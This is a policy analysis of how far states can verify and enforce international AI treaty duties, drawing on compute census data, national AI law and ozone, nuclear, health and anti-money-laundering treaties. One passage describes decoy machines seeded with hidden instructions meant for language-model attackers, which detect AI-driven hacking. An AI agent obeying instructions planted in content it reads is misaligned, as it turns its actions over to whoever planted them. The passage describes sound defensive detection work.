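Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three ways a country might control AI computing: the chips can be on its territory, its companies can own the data centers, or its companies can make the chips (*人工智能计算主权*, a Chinese posting of their 2025 paper on AI compute sovereignty). They examined nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, those companies had 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centers), and 132 of the regions had AI chips.

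The 132 regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training and nine had only chips suited to inference. More than 150 countries had none of these chips. Deloitte's account of the same research gives 34 countries, also with 24 at training level, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32. These small differences may come from successive drafts and don't affect the argument.

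Combining the figures from ITPro and The Decoder shows how often the host and the operator are in different countries:

| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for companies, Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 57 | Not counted |

At least 78 of the 84 regions outside the United States and China therefore belong to American or Chinese companies. The true share is lower because the researchers left out local companies and looked only at American, Chinese and European ones.

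The count has other limits. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the method, warns that the count records which types of chip a site offers but not how many. A site with a few dozen H100s counts the same as one with 50,000, so the figure of 24 doesn't mean 24 countries could host a frontier training run. The method also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers. The figures are getting old too, since governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

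The broad pattern probably still holds. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in these companies' clouds, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* puts Africa and Latin America's combined share of the world's AI computing capacity at 3%.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states with AI chips on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI. They call countries with chips for developing models the Compute North, those with chips only for running them the Compute South, and those with neither the Compute Desert. Their argument is persuasive for training, because an inspector who can enter a data center can count the chips and install sensors. It is weaker for misuse. In the bank example, South African officials could inspect the data center where the model ran, but they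 would still need the American company's help to find out who sent a particular request. Kenya has no such data center to inspect, but that matters little if its duty is to prevent fraud.

Some states may soon host large AI clusters while having few binding rules on AI. Deloitte lists a planned 1-gigawatt AI cluster in the United Arab Emirates. The cluster would draw slightly more power than Colossus 2, so it could probably complete a training run of 10^26 operations within days. Yet Schwab and colleagues found only two binding AI provisions in the Emirates, both conditional prohibitions in the data protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai. The Emirates could comply with a training cap largely by admitting foreign inspectors, so a cap might not require many more rules. A duty to prevent misuse of the models running there would require much more from Emirati authorities.

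### What the law allows

Schwab and colleagues read each jurisdiction's statutes, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model proposed most of the database entries, a researcher checked every one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The result was 382 provisions from 101 documents.

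Only 85 of those provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of the binding ones. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, although EU law covers two of them, France and Germany.

The findings on detection are more damaging, since 56% of the 127 prohibitions do not specify who would notice a breach. Most of the rest either leave monitoring to the company or agency bound by the rule or do not name a monitor. Only about eight of the 127 assign it to someone else, such as a police force or a certification body. Absolute bans do worse, with 27 of 39 specifying no means of detection. Schwab and colleagues explain that these bans are often in criminal statutes, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing.

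Eight jurisdictions impose no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have only the EU's duty. In the other jurisdictions, the researchers found 27 reporting provisions, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no provider in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

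Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Six of the 136 provisions on testing are binding, and two of those six apply to the organisation that built the model.

These figures understate what the authorities can do. The database covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks, not ordinary law on fraud, negligence and police searches. South Africa has no provisions in the database, but its police can investigate a fraud committed with a chatbot as they would any other fraud. The database also excludes defense and national security, where some governments may have considerable powers they do not publish.

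A document's legal status also doesn't always show how much force it has. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The UAE central bank's guidance note on AI is formally advisory, but a bank that ignored it would risk its license. Chile's consumer agency recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves this way.

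On this evidence, weak legal powers are not found mainly in weaker states. Schwab and colleagues scored each jurisdiction on its economy, defense, resources, diplomacy and institutions. Japan ranked third but has no binding provisions, while Brazil ranked twelfth and has 18. Peru ranked second from last but has a binding criminal statute.

Legal ambition and physical access do not always go together either. South Africa was the only African country in the cloud census and is the only jurisdiction where Schwab and colleagues found nothing. Kenya and Nigeria were not in the census, but each has drafted a bill, not yet passed, that would impose some of the most demanding duties on providers in the sample.

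### Getting records from a foreign provider

Even a well-drafted duty is of little use if the evidence stays with a company abroad. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not, so in most places the organisation that wrote the assessment can keep it to itself.

The EU has the strongest powers in the sample. Its AI Office can demand information from providers, test models itself, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The size of the European market gives providers a reason to cooperate. But Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and notes repeated delays in implementing the AI Act.

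Smaller states might hope to benefit from European rules without enforcing any of their own, as many did when companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with EU privacy law. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen with AI. Schwab and colleagues describe one view, that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers, since a second, thinner set of documents costs very little to produce. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and companies that signed the code won't want to build a different model for each market.

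If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests to comply with EU rules, the model will probably refuse them in Kenya as well. But Kenyan officials would not automatically receive the test results or the logs. A deploying state could therefore have fairly well-protected users and still be unable to prove this to its treaty partners.

Governments without the EU's powers have other ways to get evidence. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to complete check sheets, with verification before release and after a major update. In India, online intermediaries can lose legal protection if they fail to report certain offenses. Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* describes large American companies adapting their products for government buyers around the world, and a government could ask for access to logs in its contract with one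 of these companies. Mottley's proposal would similarly make the power to shut a system down a condition of sale in Barbados.

The approach depends on how much the provider wants the country's business. A provider might accept conditions from Japan that it would refuse from a country with a few thousand paying customers. If it left the smaller market, people there could still disguise their location to reach the service, or download an open-weight model. The government would then have neither the records nor a contract to enforce.

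Local staff also make monitoring easier. Amazon is spending almost €8 billion on a cloud service in Germany that EU citizens are supposed to run, according to Deloitte. European authorities could summon those employees for questioning. Few governments can expect an investment of that size, so in most places the people who understand the system will be abroad.

### Staff and skill

Staff and skill are the hardest parts of monitoring capacity to compare. Schwab and colleagues recorded the powers each authority has on paper, but not its staff, budget or technical ability, which they list as subjects for future research. The charge is largely about these, so their study can neither confirm nor refute it.

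The limited evidence suggests that rich governments are short of staff too. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the EU's AI Office has too few resources for its mandate, and that companies may end up leading the implementation of its code of practice. The office has contracted METR to help assess the risk that developers lose control of a model. Canada's national research council was recently still advertising for people to evaluate frontier models.

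If the EU and Canada have trouble finding specialists, smaller states will presumably have more. However, they may not need the same specialists. Testing whether a frontier model can help build a weapon takes rare skills, while checking whether a hospital keeps records of its AI system's errors takes knowledge of hospitals, which most governments already have on staff. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they had anything to do with AI.

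Those older bodies also have most of the enforcement power. About 48% of all the bodies can enforce rules, but only four of the 31 created specifically for AI can, and one of those four exists only in Kenya's unpassed bill. Guidance from financial supervisors provides 15 of the 55 recommendations in the study that an authority with enforcement powers could act on, although it comes from only four documents. Supervisors already have a list of banks, question them routinely and can penalize those that don't answer.

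A bank supervisor can question only banks, and usually only about events already within its remit. An AI failure that caused no data breach, suspicious payment or interruption of service might not have to be reported to anyone, however serious it was. No authority in the sample is responsible for combining reports from different providers and sectors, so if the same model failed in a bank, a port and a hospital, three regulators might each record a minor problem without seeing the connection.

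### What is known about poorer states

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their twenty jurisdictions, chosen partly for economic or regional weight, cannot represent the whole world. The sample includes India, Kenya and Nigeria but no low-income country. If several of the richer jurisdictions have no reporting duty, poorer states may be even less likely to have one, but this is a guess, and the Kenyan bill is a reason to be cautious about it.

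Other evidence about poorer states mostly concerns infrastructure. The World Bank reports that in 2024 the United States had half of the world's secure internet servers and other high-income countries had 41%, leaving 9% for everyone else. Per person, the United States had about 200 times as many as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as a low-income one. High-income countries also had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 most powerful computing systems in June 2025. A country with very few servers probably has few engineers who know how to examine one. But these figures only measure machines, and a government could have a competent cybercrime unit even if its country has few servers.

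Rankings of government AI readiness or national cybersecurity would be more relevant, but they would not be enough to establish whether a state can monitor deployment. A ministry can be good at using AI or defending its own networks without having any right to see an American provider's logs.

Taking part in international bodies is another rough sign of capacity. Kenya belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where national testing bodies work together and its officials can presumably learn testing methods. But Kenya still has no binding law, and its government has not yet set up the reporting channel promised in its national strategy. None of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was finished.

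Weak monitoring may also do more harm in poorer states. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* predicts that AI disruption will fall most heavily on the populations least prepared to manage it. This is a reason to want good monitoring in those states, but it doesn't show how much already exists.

### Evidence against the charge

Many AI-deploying states are rich and well administered, so a lack of AI chips is poor evidence that a government can't supervise people who use AI. In a 2023 pilot of the cloud census, which covered six companies, the OECD found AI chips in only 17 of its member countries and none in the other 21. Most OECD members are wealthy democracies with experienced regulators. Some of the 21 will have acquired chips since, but Chile still had none in the later count. It has courts, a financial supervisor and a consumer agency that has already changed how companies use chatbots.

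Local authorities also often see local harm before anyone else. If a model gives dangerous advice to patients in Peru, a Peruvian hospital will probably know before an American regulator. Some governments have adapted existing reporting channels to collect this kind of evidence. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or deepfakes. India's computer emergency response team lists AI-assisted hacking among the events that organisations must report within six hours.

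This answers only part of the charge. A local authority can report that a bank lost money, but it often can't tell whether a model helped, which model it was, or whether the provider's safeguards failed. Knowing about the loss may be enough for a duty to report harm, but a duty to prevent misuse requires the other facts as well.

A state without large data centers also has little to prove about training. Under the earlier example's cap of 10^26 operations, a prohibited run would need a site drawing about 25 megawatts for 100 days. On an island with a peak supply of 150 megawatts, that would be a sixth of the total, and the power company would almost certainly notice. The government could declare that it had no such site and let foreign inspectors check the electricity records. Even a poor state could show convincingly that it complies, which gives it something to offer in a negotiation.

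The advantage shrinks if the cap is low. A run of 10^24 operations would need a site of only about 1 megawatt. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a state would also have to find much smaller unregistered clusters, which could be in a university basement. A government with few technical staff might then find the training duty difficult.

### Duties and types of state

The table covers the five duties for each of four types of state. The entries for poorer deploying states are the least certain because they are based on a few countries' laws and on infrastructure figures.

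| Duty | AI-developing state | Host state without a frontier developer | Richer deploying state with few AI chips | Poorer deploying state with few AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Has the most to prove, but can inspect its own sites and companies | Can admit inspectors, though foreign companies often run the sites | Little to prove if the cap is high | Little to prove if the cap is high, but a low cap would strain its staff |
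| Approval before training | Needs experts who can judge training plans | Has to stop foreign tenants from starting unapproved runs | Seldom applies | Seldom applies |
| Access control | Can compel its own providers to show customer files | Can enter the building, but customer files may be abroad | Can set conditions when it buys AI services | Can set conditions, but providers may refuse them |
| Misuse prevention | Best access to logs, though these may not show intent | Needs the provider's help to identify users | Can supervise local firms and investigate damage, but needs foreign logs | Can see some of the damage, and has the least leverage to obtain logs |
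| Incident reporting | Can audit developers' closed alerts | Can require reports from data center operators | Can collect reports from banks, hospitals and other supervised firms | Can collect some reports, but may have no reporting law and few people to check them |

The charge is accurate about the last column for misuse prevention and, less certainly, for incident reporting and access control. It is only partly accurate about the third column, because a richer deploying state can supervise its own banks and hospitals but still depends on foreign companies for evidence about the model. It is wrong about training caps, at least high ones, because the states with the fewest chips can meet them most easily.

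Misuse prevention is hard in every column. The United States has more power over OpenAI and Anthropic than any other government, yet members of Congress have struggled to get records from both companies. A poor deploying state would have to get the same kind of records from abroad. It is unclear how common that situation would be, because the cloud census shows which countries have no AI chips, but not how many of them have a regulator that could make a foreign provider respond to its requests.

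## How earlier treaties dealt with states that could not monitor

Treaty drafters in other fields have also dealt with governments that couldn't detect breaches on their own territory. Under the ozone treaty, governments count chemicals at factories and borders, so they don't have to watch individual users. Nuclear inspectors do few checks in states with very little nuclear material. Global health rules give every state the same duty to detect outbreaks, whether or not it has the laboratories to do so. The body that sets standards against money laundering publishes a list of states whose supervision is too weak.

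### Counting ozone-depleting chemicals at the border

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Hundreds of millions of people owned something that contained CFCs, and no government could have checked them all. The treaty limits each country's consumption instead. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) hosts the treaty's secretariat, and UNEP's *Article 1*, the treaty's list of definitions, gives the formula:

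consumption = production + imports − exports

Production excludes any amount that a country destroys by an approved method or uses up in making other chemicals. Recycled chemicals don't count as production either.

Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of a CFC in a year, destroys 50 and turns 150 into other chemicals. Its production counts as 800 tonnes. If it also imports 300 tonnes and exports 200, its consumption counts as 900 tonnes. (The real calculation also weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone.) A country with no chemical factories that imports 40 tonnes and exports none has a consumption of 40 tonnes. Its government can work that out from customs records, without knowing who bought the chemicals or why.

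The secretariat can check a country's declaration against its trade partners' figures. If another country reports exporting 60 tonnes to the country that declared 40, the secretariat can ask about the other 20. This check misses chemicals inside finished products because the definition leaves them out. For example, a refrigerator with CFCs in its pipes adds nothing to the importing country's figure.

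The Montreal Protocol gave a ten-year grace period to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year. Under the later, stricter timetable, rich countries had to stop consuming CFCs by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010, which gave them time to write import rules and train people to apply them.

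Rich countries also paid much of the cost. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors have pledged $5.1 billion since 1991, and the Fund has paid out $3.9 billion. It has approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. Some of the money went to setting up national ozone units, the small government offices that run the phase-out, and to training customs officers.

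The Fund's totals don't separate these costs from the cost of converting factories, which probably took most of the money. But countries that consume very little of the chemicals have received only $350 million, about 8% of all approved funding. They had few factories to convert, so offices and training presumably made up a larger share of their grants. If so, building a small state's capacity to monitor imports was cheap compared with converting an industry.

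An AI treaty could apply the same formula to AI chips. A country without a chip factory could subtract its chip exports from its imports and declare the result. But a chip can be used for years, so the treaty would have to track the whole stock and not just each year's addition.

The comparison fails for the use of models. When a criminal in Kenya uses a model in a South African data center, nothing passes through Kenyan customs, and an open-weight model crosses borders as a download. The ozone treaty could also ignore individual uses because a tonne of CFC does about the same damage wherever someone releases it. With AI, nearly all of a billion replies may be harmless and ten may help someone commit a crime, so the total supply is a poor measure of misuse.

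### Unreported CFC-11 in the atmosphere

The treaty relies on countries to declare their production honestly, and in 2018 scientists found that some production had not been declared. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, an increase of a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but leaks alone were unlikely to explain the increase, so someone was probably making more of it.

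A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions were back to about their 2008–2012 average.

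This was a success for verification, since the scientists discovered the breach without access to any factory. But emissions had been rising for about six years before anyone published the finding, and a breach of a few hundred tonnes would probably have gone unnoticed. Rigby and colleagues couldn't locate the rest of the increase, partly because few stations can detect emissions from regions such as South Asia, Africa and South America.

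Governments are still trying to fill these gaps. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) describes $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional atmospheric monitoring and $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running. The pilots are meant partly to help developing countries build their own monitoring capacity.

CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a state can't confine the evidence of its emissions to its own territory. AI has no exact equivalent, because a conversation with a model leaves no such public trace.

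Providers' records, such as those that exposed the Russian research center, are probably the nearest substitute because they cover users in many countries. But they leave out people who run open-weight models themselves. Outsiders also can't repeat the observation, as atmospheric scientists can by taking another sample, so a government that doubts OpenAI's account has to ask OpenAI.

Decoy computers could be a more independent source of evidence. Security researchers connect deliberately vulnerable machines to the internet and record the attacks on them, without needing permission from the attacker's government. In 2024 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, began adding to such decoys hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a human hacker would probably ignore. A network of these decoys in many countries could show that AI-driven attacks were increasing even if every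 state reported none.

Decoys wouldn't detect fraud or propaganda. They would also rarely reveal which state had failed in its duty, because an attacker can route an attack through computers in several other countries. Rigby and colleagues used wind patterns to trace the chemical to particular provinces, but the origin of internet traffic is much easier to disguise.

### Lighter inspection for states with little nuclear material

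The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Many of these states have almost no nuclear material, perhaps a little uranium in a university laboratory. Since the 1970s, the agency has offered them a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine reporting and inspection. To qualify, a state has to hold less than certain amounts of nuclear material, such as 1 kilogram of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and have none in a reactor or similar facility. About 100 states have had such a protocol.

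The limits leave a margin of safety. The IAEA assumes a state needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, so a state at the limit would have an eighth of that. The protocol saves work for inspectors and for small governments that might have nobody trained to keep nuclear accounts.

The original protocol was weak because a state didn't have to send the agency a list of its nuclear material, and inspectors had no practical way to check that the state qualified. A state could also build a reactor and tell the agency only six months before bringing in the fuel.

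In September 2005, the IAEA's board tightened the terms of its small quantities protocol. States with the revised protocol have to report what they hold, admit inspectors when the agency asks, and notify it as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. A state that has or plans a facility no longer qualifies. But the board could not impose the new terms on states with existing protocols, and some were slow to accept them. The board approved Saudi Arabia's agreement three months before the change, and the country kept the old terms until the end of 2024, although by then it had been building a research reactor for years.

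An AI treaty could also exempt states with few chips from routine inspection while still requiring them to declare their stock and admit inspectors on request. Finishing a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, so an exemption with the same margin as the plutonium limit would cover states with up to about 3,600. For a cap of 10^24 operations, the limit would be about 36 chips, which a single university could exceed.

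Copying the nuclear limits this way would be risky. A state with one kilogram of plutonium cannot get to 8 kilograms by waiting, but the same 3,600 chips could complete the run of 10^26 operations in a little over two years. A developer might also spread the run over chips rented in eight exempt states. An AI exemption would therefore need a lower limit, or a rule that any long training run must be declared wherever it takes place.

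Public information can help a Verifier keep track of states that inspectors seldom visit. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers whether each of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. One is a database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Each analyst covers certain countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day checking the entries.

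Krawec considers a public database of this kind for AI highly feasible because researchers could build it without any state's consent. She rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories as low because no international body has the power to demand them. The database would cost a poor state nothing, but it would contain little about a country with few journalists. Under another IAEA scheme, states can volunteer information about transactions too small to fall under their obligations. A small host state might do the same with chips to reassure its neighbors.

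The comparison with nuclear safeguards works only for limits on training. A state needs plutonium to build a plutonium bomb, but millions of people can use AI in a state that has no AI chips. It would make no sense to exempt that state from deployment duties because it lacks hardware.

### A duty to detect every outbreak

The International Health Regulations are closer to a deployment duty because they apply to what happens inside every country. Under the version in force since 2007, each of the 196 member states must assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours of learning about it. If the outbreak could be an international emergency, the state has another 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). States must also maintain the surveillance, laboratories and trained staff that this requires. The original deadline was 2012, but many states missed it and received extensions.

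States score their own capacity every year. They choose one of five levels for each item on a questionnaire, and each level is worth 20 points out of 100. According to WHO, Canada gave itself 96 for 2024 and Timor-Leste gave itself 51, while the global average was 64. *Advancing IHR capacities in the DRC* reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo's score for 2022 was 36. Its government said it had no capacity to monitor diseases that pass from animals to people or to carry out health controls at its borders.

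Three countries aren't enough to establish a pattern, but an outside rating, the Global Health Security Index, supports the same conclusion. *Socioeconomic inequality and decomposition of core capacity in global health security* reports average 2021 scores of 51 for high-income countries, 40 for upper-middle-income countries and 26 for low-income countries. Low-income countries scored about half as high as high-income ones, which themselves earned only about half the possible points.

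Low scores may understate what a state can do with a familiar problem. Congo has detected more than a dozen Ebola outbreaks since 1976, often with foreign help. Similarly, a government with little general capacity to monitor AI might become good at recognising one common type of fraud.

#### Self-scores and outside evaluations

Since 2016, WHO has also organised voluntary evaluations by outside experts. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 of these evaluations with the scores the same states gave themselves in the same year. The self-scores were on average 13 points higher, or about two-thirds of a level.

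| Income group | Average excess of self-score over outside score | 95% interval | Evaluations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.5 points | 5.6 to 17.4 | 24 |
| Lower-middle | 16.9 points | 12.1 to 21.6 | 34 |
| Upper-middle | 15.0 points | 8.2 to 21.8 | 18 |
| High | 11.0 points | 4.4 to 17.6 | 19 |

Poor states therefore had less capacity than rich ones but did not exaggerate it noticeably more. The two scores differed most for states in the middle of the scale. Governments presumably know when they have no laboratory, but can more easily overrate a system that partly works. The scale also explains some of this, since a state close to 100 can't overrate itself by much.

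The average gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023. WHO had rewritten both questionnaires in the meantime, so clearer definitions may have narrowed the gap as much as greater honesty did. Bishowkarma and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for WHO, found no significant average difference on 25 of the 28 items they compared, but only 22 evaluations took place in the later period, and a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference.

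States that never invite evaluators may exaggerate more, because the evaluations are voluntary and a government expecting one has a reason to report modestly that year. More than half of the comparisons came from WHO's African region and only two from the Americas, so the averages are weak evidence about some parts of the world.

Across the whole period, early-warning surveillance was among the items that states overrated most, by more than 20 points on average. Even in the latest questionnaires, they rated the office that handles reports to WHO significantly higher than the evaluators did. A duty to report AI incidents would rely most on these abilities, so a treaty body should be especially careful about accepting a state's own scores for them.

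Outside evaluation has limits too. Bishowkarma and colleagues cite studies that found no clear link between either type of score and how well countries coped with COVID-19. Many countries that scored high on the Global Health Security Index struggled to control the virus. An outside evaluator and a government could therefore agree about the country's AI regulator and both be wrong about how it would perform in an emergency.

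#### Who pays, and who gets the blame

The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations (IHR) gave states expensive duties but, unlike the ozone treaty, no fund to help pay for them. According to *Accountability of Member States for Achieving the IHR Core Capacities* (Legge, 2025), criticism of states lacking the required capacities grew from 2008 and fell largely on low-income countries. From 2014, the response moved toward outside inspections, which were voluntary at first. Governments did not agree to create a mechanism to coordinate funding until 2024. An agreement that required every state to monitor AI use but gave the poorest no money for it would probably lead to the same dispute.

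States that detect problems can also suffer for reporting them. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and the government reported it promptly. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that reported a serious AI incident might worry about losing investors or access to a model, so a treaty would need to include a promise that an honest report wouldn't lead to either loss.

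One part of the International Health Regulations would transfer well to AI. WHO can use news reports and other unofficial sources, and a state must give a first reply within 24 hours when WHO asks about a possible outbreak. An AI treaty body could do the same with press reports or a provider's records. A state that had missed an incident could then investigate it, while a state that had hidden one would have to lie or refuse to answer.

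The comparison is weaker for identifying the cause. A laboratory can identify a virus from a patient's sample, and a foreign laboratory can repeat the test. A defrauded bank usually needs the provider's logs to find the cause. Donors can pay for a laboratory and train its staff, but the same money wouldn't give a regulator power over a company abroad.

### Peer reviews and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Like a duty to prevent misuse of AI, these standards are mostly about supervision. A government can show that it makes banks identify their customers, inspects the banks and penalizes those that break the rules, but it can't prove that no bank ever handled a criminal's money.

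Experts from other governments review each state's laws and how well they work in practice. The latest round began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). This round gives more weight to results than earlier ones did. A state with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them can go on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. States that don't cooperate can go on a second list, often called the blacklist.

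FATF's grey list had 22 entries in June 2026 (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). They included Haiti, Kenya, South Sudan, Vietnam and Yemen, but also Kuwait and Monaco. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which left 18. Vietnam stayed on the list and received a warning about the slow pace of its reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

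The blacklist still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), FATF wants other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply stricter checks to dealings with Myanmar.

#### What a listing costs

The grey list does not formally restrict transactions, but foreign banks and investors may avoid a listed country because dealing with it is too much trouble. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP when a country was listed. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate a smaller fall in banking and capital inflows, between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP.

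For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, the first estimate implies a loss of $760 million in inflows and the second a loss of $130 million to $260 million. The two studies measure slightly different things. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the review, so one would expect their figure to be lower. Several earlier studies found little or no effect. One that counted payments between banks found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer, with no consistent change in the number they sent.

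Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Only 40% to 70% of the fall reversed after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The effects on the poorest states are less certain. Kida and Paetzold had capital-flow data for 121 economies but quarterly GDP figures, some of them estimated, for only 89, and the poorest countries are probably among the least likely to publish quarterly figures.

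These costs give governments a strong reason to improve their supervision, but money laundering may not fall as a result. Lagarda and Verastegui say they did not measure whether it does. They cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. Such a government might pass the required laws and open the required offices without catching many more criminals.

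Governments have recently reduced the pressure on poor states. In October 2024, FATF changed its criteria so that it would normally consider the least developed countries for listing only if they posed a significant risk, and would give them two years to improve instead of one. In Britain, firms have had to apply extra checks automatically only to dealings with blacklisted countries since 30 June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Firms still have to consider a country's risk in other cases, so some may continue to avoid grey-listed countries.

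#### Peer review of AI supervision

Peer review would suit deployment duties because reviewers could read a regulator's files, interview its staff and check what it did about past complaints, without seeing every customer's conversations. They could also compare regulators in similar countries. Reviews held several years apart would miss changes in AI, so a treaty would need shorter updates in between.

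The main difference is who has the records. A bank operating in Kenya needs a license from Kenyan authorities, who can demand its records and revoke the license. An American AI company may have no office there. If reviewers gave Kenya a poor rating because it couldn't obtain the company's logs, they would be penalizing it for lacking a power that only the United States may have.

Listing a state could also make monitoring worse. When foreign banks stop dealing with a country, some of its trade moves into cash and informal channels, which are harder to supervise. AI use could likewise become harder to monitor if AI providers withdrew from a listed state and its users turned to open-weight models.

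## Assigning duties to those who hold the evidence

If a treaty made the United States responsible for producing an American company's logs, the treaty body would not have to give Kenya a poor rating for lacking them. Drafters could assign every duty this way, giving each state only duties for which it, or a company under its law, holds the evidence. They could do this in several ways, and a treaty would probably need more than one.

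### Duties on providers and their home states

The most direct approach is to make AI providers identify their customers, run the required filters and keep records. The state whose law governs the provider would have to enforce these duties, and other states would have the right to request relevant records.

If AI companies answered to their home states, a few governments could handle all the requests for records. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American companies that build frontier systems at five to ten. If 190 states each had to get records directly from ten companies, they would need 1,900 separate arrangements. A home state can also fine a company, search its offices and question its managers.

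The drawback is that everyone else depends on a government that may not want to find the provider at fault, because the provider may be one of its country's most valuable companies and the victims may live in a country it seldom thinks about.

Other states would notice some failures themselves. If the treaty gave the home state ten working days to answer a request about a suspected crime, the requesting state would know when an answer was late. A false answer that no record exists is harder to detect, so the treaty could allow tests. Officials might open 20 accounts, send harmless requests that the filters should flag, and later ask for the records without revealing that the accounts were tests. If the provider's searches missed 15% of accounts at random, there would be a 96% chance that they missed at least one of the 20. However, the tests wouldn't catch a provider that lied about only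 one embarrassing case.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US export control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much a home state controls. It reached the company by letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the models' release. Its ban on foreign nationals covered people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

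Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Two weeks later, the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Fable 5 came back for everyone, but Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its other Mythos partners, including foreign ones, could have access. Defenders abroad therefore had to wait for the US government to decide.

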